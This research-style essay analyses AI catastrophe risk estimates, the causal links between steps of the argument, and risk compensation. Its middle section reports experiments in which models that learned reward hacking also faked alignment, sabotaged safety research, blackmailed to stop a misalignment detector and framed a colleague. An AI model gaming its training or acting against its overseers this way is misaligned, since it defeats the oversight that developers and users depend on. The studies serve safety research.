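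The effect in the real survey was smaller. In reply to another comment, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers and compared the results:

| Type of average | Answers mixed at random | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers lowered the result by 30 to 45 per cent, though this range is approximate because some respondents skipped questions. The choice of average made a much larger difference, and several commenters objected to it. If we don't know which of several worlds we live in, our overall probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the risks in those worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. In the simulation, 7.6 per cent of worlds had a risk above 35 per cent. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the total, which is already more than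 1.6. Bates defended the geometric mean as a sensible default for combining forecasts, but said that the spread of results mattered more than any single figure.

The commenters seem to me right about the average, at least for anyone who has to decide how much to spend on prevention.

 

The survey has a more basic limitation for choosing an intervention, because correlation between people's answers is not correlation between events. If all 42 respondents had accepted the four-step example exactly, they would all have given the same answers (34, 57, 78 and 87 per cent). Those answers would show no correlation, even though a shared cause connects all four steps. Conversely, a cheerful forecaster and a gloomy one can produce a strong correlation between unconnected steps. Mixing the answers removes a bias if the correlation comes from temperament, but it discards the most important information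 if the correlation comes from different beliefs about a real shared cause.

### Are the superforecasters just more optimistic?

In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares his estimates with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The forecasting company Good Judgment collected their views with funding from Carlsmith's employer and published the final figures in May 2023.

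| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, estimated as a whole | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figures imply a 42 per cent chance that the first three steps all occur, twice Carlsmith's 21 per cent, but only a 0.5 per cent chance that the last three then follow, about a fiftieth of his 25 per cent. A single outlook, such as general optimism, can't explain this pattern, because it would shift both figures in the same direction. Two outlooks might explain it if the superforecasters are more worried than Carlsmith about how companies will develop AI, but far more confident that society will contain the damage.

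The comparison sets one person against the median of a group, so it doesn't show whether the individual superforecasters who worried most about one step also worried most about the others. The last row concerns whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question, and a good record of predicting events may not help much with that. He became somewhat less sure of his own view after seeing the results, but he did not move far towards the superforecasters, mainly because their written arguments did not persuade him.

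Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most about disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs. In Bates's survey, the self-described experts also differed most from the respondents as a whole on this step (76 per cent, compared with 57). Evidence about whether people could contain a system that had already begun to do serious damage would therefore resolve more of the disagreement than further evidence about incentives, on which the estimates are similar.

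### Why closing one route may open another

Medical sociologists have long studied a cause that seems to keep having the same effect after its original mechanisms are removed. When infections such as typhoid and tuberculosis were leading causes of death, poorer people died earlier than richer people. High-income countries have since brought those diseases under control, but poorer people there still die earlier, now often from cancer and heart disease.

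*Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (Link and Phelan, 1995) explains this by calling socio-economic status a "fundamental cause". Status gives people resources such as money, knowledge and useful connections, which they can use against whatever threatens their health at the time. If a government removes one mechanism that links poverty to disease, richer people can still use their resources to avoid the next threat or benefit first from the next treatment, and the health gap reappears. Phelan and Link (2015) write that the mechanisms "are reliably replaced" as long as resources remain unequal.

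Competitive pressure could have a similar effect on AI companies. Suppose a law requires three months of tests before any release. A company in a close race might make up the time by cutting back its monitoring or by using the system internally before the tests are finished. The pressure gives it a reason to keep looking for shortcuts, and it has the money and expertise to try many of them.

Which intervention is better can depend on whether another route to catastrophe might replace a blocked one. In the example with two routes, blocking one cut the risk by 39 per cent, while halving the chance of the hard case cut it by 29 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that an equally dangerous route replaces the blocked one, the expected cut from blocking it falls to 19 per cent. Halving the chance of the hard case, the shared cause, is better if the chance of replacement is above about 26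 per cent.

*No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* (Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy, 2024) tested the health theory in monasteries, where status brings few extra resources. It studied 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959. The "padres" had university degrees and mostly held leading positions, while the "brothers" had jobs such as cook, gardener or gatekeeper. Both groups had the same housing, comparable food and equal access to medical care. Their survival did not differ by a statistically significant amount in any generation, although the main causes of death changed enormously over the period.

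The theory predicts this result, but it isn't the only explanation. The monasteries equalised housing, food, medical care and social support all at once, and these are the mechanisms that supposedly get replaced. We would see the same result if dealing with enough mechanisms together removed the gap.

Other evidence is mixed. Schmitz and colleagues cite several studies in which the gap between social groups is wider for preventable causes of death, where resources can make a difference, than for causes that nobody knows how to prevent. But they also cite findings that the gap is not always wider in countries with more economic inequality, which is hard to explain if unequal resources cause the gap. According to *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland*, universal healthcare may not be enough to close the gap, because disadvantaged people may lack the resources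 to protect their health or be unable to use the ones they have.

The comparison with AI fails in one important respect, because Link and Phelan set out to explain a gap between groups, not the total number of deaths. Controlling typhoid saved many lives even though the gap between rich and poor remained. People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe care about the total risk, so a measure that doesn't change the underlying cause may still be well worth taking.

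Replacement also takes time and requires an alternative. The monks' causes of death changed over more than a century, whereas a dangerous period in AI development might last only a few years, and a blocked route could stay blocked for that long. Some steps, such as building the system, have no alternative. However, unlike a disease, a capable system with harmful goals might look for a way round each new obstacle, and could find one much faster than a company looking for a loophole.

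### The case against working upstream

Broad causes are usually harder to change than single steps. Suppose a campaign for an international agreement has a 5 per cent chance of halving the probability of the hard case, while an engineering project has a 50 per cent chance of halving the probability of one required step in both hard and easy cases. In the four-step example, the campaign lowers the expected risk by about 2.5 per cent and the project lowers it by 25 per cent. If they cost the same, the campaign's chance of success would have to be about ten times as high to match the project.

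Upstream work is also harder to evaluate. A company can test its inspectors by planting flaws and counting how many they find, but there is no way to count the reckless releases that a calmer industry would have avoided. Even if companies did become more careful, the upstream work might not be the reason.

An apparent upstream cause may be partly an effect. Link and Phelan describe a long-running dispute about whether low status makes people ill or illness lowers their status. A large study in Israel found that low status was the more important cause of depression in women, but for schizophrenia the evidence favoured the explanation that illness lowers status. Competitive pressure may also be both a cause and an effect. It may lead companies to skip tests, but a company that skips tests and releases a system early also puts pressure on its rivals. If skipping tests causes the pressure more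 than it results from it, enforcing the tests would ease the pressure, and a general campaign against racing would target an effect rather than its cause.

Health researchers have dealt with this problem by studying events that a patient's illness could not have caused. One group compared car workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed with workers whose plants stayed open, and found that the closures harmed mental health. AI researchers could look for similar events. If a fire at a chip factory delayed one company's new system, they could check whether its rivals used the extra time for more tests. A clear increase in testing would be some evidence that pressure from rivals affects safety, though a single delay could not show what a lasting change in that pressure would do.

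Link and Phelan complain that their colleagues keep losing interest in social conditions and moving on to factors closer to the disease. Some epidemiologists see this as progress because they think social status is only a proxy for the real causes. Link and Phelan make a good case that it is more than a proxy. But the factors closer to the disease are often the ones doctors know how to treat, and a vaccine can work without any change in the distribution of wealth.

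A reliable way to shut down AI systems could be similarly useful. It would help whether or not companies were racing, provided they installed it, it worked in the hard case, and every route to catastrophe required shutdown to fail. These conditions are demanding, but engineers can test some of them. Addressing earlier causes makes more sense where nobody can find a step that meets the conditions, or where companies have already found ways around the last few rules.

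## When does an improvement at one step carry over to later steps?

A reliable shutdown would act after most of the other steps had occurred. One reason to act earlier is that preventing one step may also make later steps less likely. This happens only if the earlier step helps cause the later ones, and a correlation between them isn't enough to show that it does.

### One correlation, two structures

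In an invented example, A is the event that an AI system learns to cheat on its training tasks, and B is the event that it has harmful aims. A has a probability of 50 per cent. B has a probability of 60 per cent if A occurs and 10 per cent if it doesn't, so overall

P(B) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

Perhaps learning to cheat gives the system harmful aims. If developers then halve the chance of cheating, the probability of harmful aims falls to

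0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225.

But a shared cause, such as carelessly chosen training data, could produce the same correlation without any direct link. Halving the chance of cheating would then leave the chance of B at 35 per cent, because the systems that no longer cheat have still learned from the same data. If the halving is uniform, the share of non-cheating systems with harmful aims would rise from 10 to 27 per cent.

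The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an everyday example. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her likely to eat bananas and also likely to get migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 65 per cent on days when she eats a banana and 12 per cent on days when she doesn't. If she started deciding deliberately whether to eat one, the chance would be 26 per cent either way, so giving up bananas would deprive her of something she enjoys without preventing any migraines.

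The amount of carry-over from A to B is

change in P(B) = change in P(A) × [P(B | do(A)) − P(B | do(not A))].

The bracketed term is the difference A makes to B when someone sets A from outside. In the example, it is 0.5 if cheating explains the whole correlation and zero if the training data explain it. If cheating explains half the gap, halving A lowers B by about 6 percentage points. The formula assumes that the intervention affects B only through A, and that A has the same effect on B in the futures the intervention changes as in the others.

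The effect of an improvement usually shrinks along a chain. Suppose that B in turn raises the probability of C from 10 to 50 per cent. If A affects C only through B, halving the probability of A lowers that of B by 12.5 percentage points but that of C by only 5, from 24 to 19 per cent. An improvement several steps earlier may therefore do little to prevent the last step, even if each step does cause the next.

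### When the structure matters

If a catastrophe needs both A and B, uniformly halving the probability of A halves the risk under either structure, as it did in the four-step example. A system might, for instance, be able to cause a catastrophe only if it has harmful aims and also passes the safety tests by cheating. Halving the probability of harmful aims then lowers the probability of both from 30 to 15 per cent. Carry-over to B does not reduce the risk further, because B without A was already harmless.

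The answers differ if B is harmful without A. A system with harmful aims might do damage even if it had never learned to cheat, and reducing cheating lowers that risk only if there is a direct link between cheating and harmful aims.

They also differ if the intervention works only in some cases. Suppose the shared cause makes a third of futures hard cases, in which cheating is certain and harmful aims have a probability of 85 per cent. In the other two thirds, the easy cases, the probabilities are 25 and 10 per cent. These figures reproduce the original correlation exactly. A measure that eliminates cheating only in easy cases reduces the overall probability of cheating by a third, but it hardly changes the probability that cheating and harmful aims occur together.

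| Change to A | B, if A causes it | B, if they share a cause | Both, if A causes B | Both, if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Halved in every case | 22.5% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Cut by a third (under a shared cause, in easy cases only) | 27% | 35% | 20% | 28% |

### Three ways to act on a direct link

When A does cause B, people can prevent A, stop A from leading to B, or correct B after it appears.

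In the example, preventing all cheating lowers the probability of harmful aims from 35 to 10 per cent. Completely breaking the link between cheating and harmful aims lowers it by the same amount, but half of the systems still cheat, which matters if cheating is harmful in itself. Neither measure lowers the probability below 10 per cent, because some systems acquire harmful aims for other reasons.

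Retraining can also correct those systems. If it removed the harmful aims from 80 per cent of the systems that had them, B would fall to 7 per cent under either causal structure. But it is hard to know whether retraining has worked, because a system might behave well in the situations its developers test and badly elsewhere.

### An experiment on cheating in training

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research tried all three kinds of intervention in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score on a training task without doing what the developers intended. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model that learned to do this would also start to behave badly in unrelated situations. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour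 is called emergent misalignment.

Researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents (artificial texts written to resemble ordinary training material). They then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where cheating was possible, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

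The overall misalignment score was the average of six tests. These covered, among other things, whether the model pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged safety research or cooperated with malicious people. Two of the tests reappear in later studies. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In the other, it can gain influence by framing a human colleague for misconduct.

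The models that learned to cheat became misaligned across the tests. According to the summary in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, and giving it sufficiently varied safety training afterwards. The first prevents the earlier step, the second breaks the link between the steps, and the third corrects the later step.

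Inoculation prompting aims to make a model safer by telling it during training that it may cheat. According to MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model learns from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so training it to cheat also strengthens the rest of that character, and permission interrupts the association. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75 to 90 per cent reduction in misalignment from the original experiment, and reports that Anthropic has begun to use the technique when it trains its Claude models.

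Correction had more uneven results. Reinforcement learning from human feedback using only chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. But up to 70 per cent of the original misalignment remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent, so a developer who looked only at the chat tests would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

### Does the link exist in other models?

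Three groups have since repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, and their results differ considerably.

| Study | Models | Did misalignment follow from cheating? | Did permission to cheat help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Yes, across the tests | Yes, by 75–90% |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes of each | Inconsistently | No clear benefit |
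| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Almost none | Not tested |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes, to about the level of models that never cheated |

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute found that their models readily learned to cheat. But when the instructions described the cheats, even the most misaligned runs had an average misalignment score of only 4 to 6 per cent. When the models had learned about cheating from synthetic documents instead, the four runs in which they took it up scored between 6 and 13 per cent. Most of the increase came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. One model framed the colleague 65 per cent of the time but scored below 6 per cent on each of the other tests listed for it.

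The comparison runs are more informative than these totals because they kept the same training but removed the opportunity to cheat. This is as close as anyone can come to setting A directly and observing B. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in its comparison run, so cheating was not clearly responsible for the whole rise.

In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. The documents were therefore a shared cause: they showed the models how to cheat and also directly made them more misaligned. Comparing an untouched model with one that had been trained on the documents and then cheated would wrongly attribute the documents' direct effect on misalignment to cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect from the documents alone.

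Yudelson and Ivanov used no documents and never told their models that cheating was possible. The models discovered it anyway and also cheated on some new tasks. One often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. Yet the models scored about zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the one about disrupting a monitor, as it had before training. The researchers also tried to strengthen the link between cheating and misalignment by rewarding a model for cheating while telling it that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned system. The model briefly cheated less, then returned to its old rate, and its misalignment scores did not change.

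Both models can become broadly misaligned under other kinds of training, so immunity doesn't explain the result. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may encourage a model to treat cheating as a single trait of a malicious character, whereas their models may have learned separate tricks. They also accept that their training may have been too weak or too narrow. Whatever the reason, preventing these models from cheating would have hardly changed their behaviour on the six tests.

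*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports the closest match to the original result. Jose and Stastny ran the training five times for each condition and combined three tests into one score. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Closing the loopholes in the tasks kept misalignment low, and so did giving the models permission to cheat. This is good evidence of a direct link in one model on one set of tasks. Together, the four studies suggest that the link is real but depends on the model and the training.

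### How a broken link can mislead

Permission to cheat has to be present while the model is training. Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could break the link in advance, so that it would stay broken in later training they did not control. Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses.

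The documents seemed to work, as the model spoke favourably of cheating, defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more leniently. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Individual runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, mainly on the test about disrupting a monitor, but the gap remained when the researchers left that test out.

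Similar documents could create a link. After reading about 19,000 documents claiming that systems that cheat prefer consequentialist ethics (judging actions by their outcomes), a model that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, adding a new association is easier than overriding one the model learned from vastly more text. They used only one model, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might override an existing one. Still, asking the model about its beliefs about cheating gave the wrong answer about the link, and the researchers discovered this only by letting the earlier step happen and checking whether the later one followed.

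The documents also made the model learn to cheat sooner and more reliably. This could cancel much of the benefit even if the link did weaken. In the A and B example, suppose an intervention lowers the probability of harmful aims after cheating from 60 to 35 per cent, but raises the probability of cheating from 50 to 80 per cent. The probability of B then falls only from 35 to 30 per cent, whereas it would have fallen to 22.5 per cent if the probability of cheating had stayed at 50 per cent.

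Giving a model permission to behave badly during training may also confine misalignment to certain situations without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction that made the wrong answers acceptable. When the same instruction appeared in later tests, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12 per cent of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 22 per cent if it had trained on another model's. In a different experiment, ordinary instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" brought out misalignment in models trained on insecure code under an inoculation prompt.

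The researchers found the same pattern after correction. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and gave it 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misalignment on standard questions fell almost to zero, but it was 0.41 per cent when an instruction asked for answers in a coding format. This small remainder came from only two of the eight questions. The 70 per cent left over on some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' agent tests is a much stronger reason to worry about correction.

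In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) question how researchers measure the benefit of inoculation. Researchers train the model with a special instruction, the inoculation prompt, and test it without that instruction, so the model may have learned to misbehave only when the instruction is there. If so, irrelevant instructions should also help. Riché and Warncke tried some, including a statement about the rotation of Venus, and found that irrelevant instructions did help in some of their seven setups. Rewording the inoculation prompt many times, so that the model could not rely on a fixed phrase, often removed much of the protection.

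They could not work out how much of the benefit this explains, and many of their results come from a single training run. There is also evidence that it doesn't explain all of the benefit. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three small models. Prompts that explicitly described the bad behaviour worked better than placebo prompts, and some protection remained when the test included the prompt.

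Neither Dubiński and colleagues nor Riché and Warncke used reinforcement learning, so their results don't overturn the finding of a 75 to 90 per cent reduction. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misalignment when a model trained on its own answers or on answers that included reasoning, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' training did both. Giving a model permission to cheat looks worthwhile for developers, but closing the loopholes is safer where possible, because developers then don't have to anticipate every situation in which the link might reappear.

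### From a training run to society

These experiments can identify a direct link because the researchers control the earlier step. They can train the same model several times, with and without the opportunity to cheat, while keeping nearly everything else the same. Both steps also happen inside one model, so training that rewards cheating can also change the model's other behaviour.

The links between the steps in Carlsmith's argument mostly depend on what people do. Whether misaligned systems go on to disempower humanity depends partly on how companies, armies and governments respond to the first serious damage, and training runs don't include those decisions. The tests put a model in a fictional office and record what it does there, so they don't measure real damage either.

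At most, the experiments suggest that reducing cheating in training could make misaligned systems less common. If misalignment makes disempowerment more likely, this would also reduce the risk of disempowerment, but the experiments don't show by how much. Companies might use AI systems more widely if they behave better, which could offset some of the gain.

Some companies that stop cutting small corners may also stop cutting large ones, but passing a mandatory test could make others complacent. A regulator who wants to rely on an improvement carrying over needs evidence about how companies behave after such tests, and evidence about language models is not a substitute.

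## Can better safety techniques raise the risk by encouraging wider use?

If a company finds a way to stop its AI systems from cheating, it may release the next one sooner, sell it to more customers or give it more important work. People often respond to a safer technology by using it more, or less carefully, which economists call risk compensation. This can cancel some or all of the benefit of a safety technique, and in principle it can leave the total risk higher than before.

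### When does wider use outweigh a safer system?

Suppose that a system can cause a catastrophe only if a company deploys it. Then

total risk = D × F,

where D is the probability that the company deploys the system and F is the probability that the system fails catastrophically once deployed. A new technique lowers F from F₀ to F₁, and the company responds by raising D from D₀ to D₁. The total risk rises if D₁ × F₁ is greater than D₀ × F₀, which is the same as

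D₁ / D₀ > F₀ / F₁.

A technique that halves F therefore raises the total risk only if D more than doubles. Suppose D starts at 0.30 and F at 0.10, so the total risk is 0.030, and the technique lowers F to 0.05.

| Probability of deployment afterwards | Total risk | Share of the expected gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no response) | 0.0150 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.0225 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.0300 | 100% |
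| 0.75 | 0.0375 | 150% |

At 0.45, the company's wider use cancels half of the gain, but the technique still lowers the risk by a quarter. Many discussions of risk compensation don't clearly distinguish this partial offset from backfire, which in the example begins only above 0.60.

This kind of backfire can't happen if the company was already likely to deploy. D can't exceed 1, so if it starts at 0.8, halving F lowers the total risk from 0.08 to at most 0.05. Risk compensation matters most where fear of failure is holding companies back. But a company that was going to deploy anyway can still respond by making the system more capable or giving it more power, which raises F. If the company built a more ambitious system with an F of 0.12 even after using the new technique, the total risk would be 0.096.

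The company's response also depends on how safe it thinks the system has become. Suppose its tests suggest that F has halved, but F has only fallen from 0.10 to 0.08. If D then rises to 0.45, the total risk rises to 0.036, although the same response would have been harmless if the tests had been right. In the experiments on cheating, the retrained models passed the chat tests but still misbehaved on some of the agent tests, so a company that relied on the chat tests could overestimate the improvement in this way.

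### Could a careful company use up the whole gain?

A company that understands the risk and has no rivals might be expected to keep at least some of the extra safety. A simple model shows that it may not. The company chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, and avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work. It gets a payoff of C + k if it avoids catastrophe and zero if it doesn't. Here k is the value of carrying on without deploying anything, measured against a catastrophe. The expected payoff is

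(C + k) × e^(−C/S),

which is highest at C = S − k, or at C = 0 if S is smaller than k.

The table sets k at 1 and assumes that no system can have a C above 3. All the numbers are invented.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the company chooses (C) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 3 | 17% |

With little safety work, deployment is too dangerous to be worthwhile, so the company doesn't deploy and there is no risk. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile, and the company then raises C more than in proportion to S, so the risk rises. It starts to fall only when C reaches its limit. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes.

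These risks are high because the company treats a catastrophe as only slightly worse than not deploying. When k is 100, the same pattern appears, but the risk never exceeds 3 per cent. The model therefore shows that a rational company can respond to better safety techniques by taking on enough extra risk to outweigh the safety gain, but it doesn't show that the resulting risk would be large.

### What competition adds

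In an August 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled companies competing to build a risky technology. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model. Each company chooses a balance between safety and performance. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets each company push performance further to beat its rivals, which can cancel the entire safety benefit.

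The outcome depends on how close companies are to a performance boundary, the point beyond which extra performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary have nothing to gain by taking more risk, so any safety improvement lowers the total risk. Companies that were limiting performance for the sake of safety can respond to the improvement by raising performance and taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because they are then already at the boundary. The model doesn't include the possibility that a safety discovery also moves the boundary outwards, in which case companies there would also offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk.

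In this model, a safety improvement can raise the total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this result highly unlikely to apply in practice. The more serious concern from the model is that the improvement's benefit could be completely offset, leaving the total risk unchanged.

In a second model, from the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), better safety techniques backfire more readily. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge, and in each period it has a fixed chance of reaching the next. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version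 is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by a smaller amount, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. They then vary the danger of the most powerful version. The last column below is calculated from their settings.

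| Chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster, per attempt | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead, and deploy the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version, the other waits, and both deploy the most powerful if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | 17% |
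| 5% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | 5% |

Lowering the danger of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent more than quadruples the overall risk, because the states are no longer frightened enough to wait. Lowering the danger to 5 per cent brings the overall risk roughly back to its original level. With higher enmity, safety improvements begin to reduce the overall risk sooner, since bitter rivals will deploy a very dangerous version anyway. However, higher enmity never makes a disaster less likely.

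The jumps are so abrupt partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. The improvement also applies only to the version they had been avoiding. A technique that made only the weaker version safer should instead give the states a reason to prefer it. This suggests that funders could ask whether a technique improves the safety of systems that companies would deploy anyway, or mainly removes an obstacle to deploying more dangerous ones.

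Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at how competing developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. Developer i's safety and performance are

sᵢ = A × (computing power for safety)^α × pᵢ^(−θ)

pᵢ = B × (computing power for performance)^β.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The variable sᵢ is the odds that developer i does not cause one. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

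When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16 per cent, because the more capable system is harder to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19 per cent. A government that gave developers cheap computing power to encourage safety research would therefore need to know how quickly the safety tax grows with performance.

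Jensen and his colleagues also find that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often increases the risk, while subsidising one that is much more safety-conscious usually reduces it. A large enough subsidy lets one developer pull so far ahead that it can achieve both high performance and high safety.

A more recent model has a result like that of Stafford and colleagues. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster, and found that the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. But these results depend on how the modellers describe winning, losing and disaster. *Information in risky technology races*, which summarises a related model, cautions against relying too heavily on any one result, including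 its own.

### How large has risk compensation been on the roads?

Theory allows anything from a small offset to backfire, so the size of the effect has to be measured. Researchers have tried to do this in road safety for half a century. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman studied these rules in 1975 and found that they had not reduced deaths. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) attributed this to drivers, who seemed to have taken more risks as accidents became less harmful to them.

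In Peltzman's analysis, extra deaths among people outside the car, such as pedestrians, cancelled the lives saved inside it. By his estimate, the rules left total deaths about the same but moved danger from the people they protected to people who gained nothing from them.

Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and the new design standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the safety devices' engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

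The question is still hard to settle. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most tests have found some offsetting behaviour, but that they used aggregate data, which can't show how an individual driver responded to a safer car. Drivers may also take years to notice that their cars are safer, so a study soon after a new rule could miss part of the response.

The evidence from motor racing is less reassuring. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One between 1963 and 1973 and estimated that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and they responded more strongly to changes that made an accident less likely to kill them. Taking more risks can help a racing driver win, which is a larger reward than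 the few minutes a commuter could save.

The offset in these studies ranges from almost nothing to the whole safety gain, and none reports a clear rise in total deaths. Partial offset is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a new safety technique, though Formula One is a reason to expect a larger offset where competition is intense.

The offset could be even larger for AI companies than for drivers. A reckless driver may die in the crash, whereas most of the people harmed by an AI catastrophe would have had no part in the decision to deploy. Drivers also see many accidents and can gradually learn how safe their cars are. Nobody can learn the probability of an existential catastrophe that way, so companies would respond to test results and arguments, which may overstate or understate the risk.

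### Did human feedback speed up AI?

The longest-running dispute about a particular safety technique concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Wentworth used as his example of safety work that companies would do anyway. In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method at OpenAI, defended that work against critics who thought it had hastened dangerous AI. He thought its commercial value had so far been small, since developers could get similar results by other means, and he expected somebody would have introduced it once there was enough money in it. He also argued that having a basic method that worked helped researchers study the problems it could not solve.

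OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which used the method, less than two months earlier. In the discussion of Christiano's post, a critic credited human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that the product had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. The critic later cited an estimate from the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January, faster than any earlier consumer application.

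Christiano replied that people were reacting to a convenient product and to several years of progress they had overlooked. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. Their estimates were closer than they first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

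Both sides cited other models as evidence. Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on highly rated answers and its successor trained with human feedback, and thought the difference was modest. The critic pointed to the early Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users, as an example of what happened when a company hadn't trained its model with human feedback. But an outsider had only guessed that Microsoft hadn't used this method, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly.

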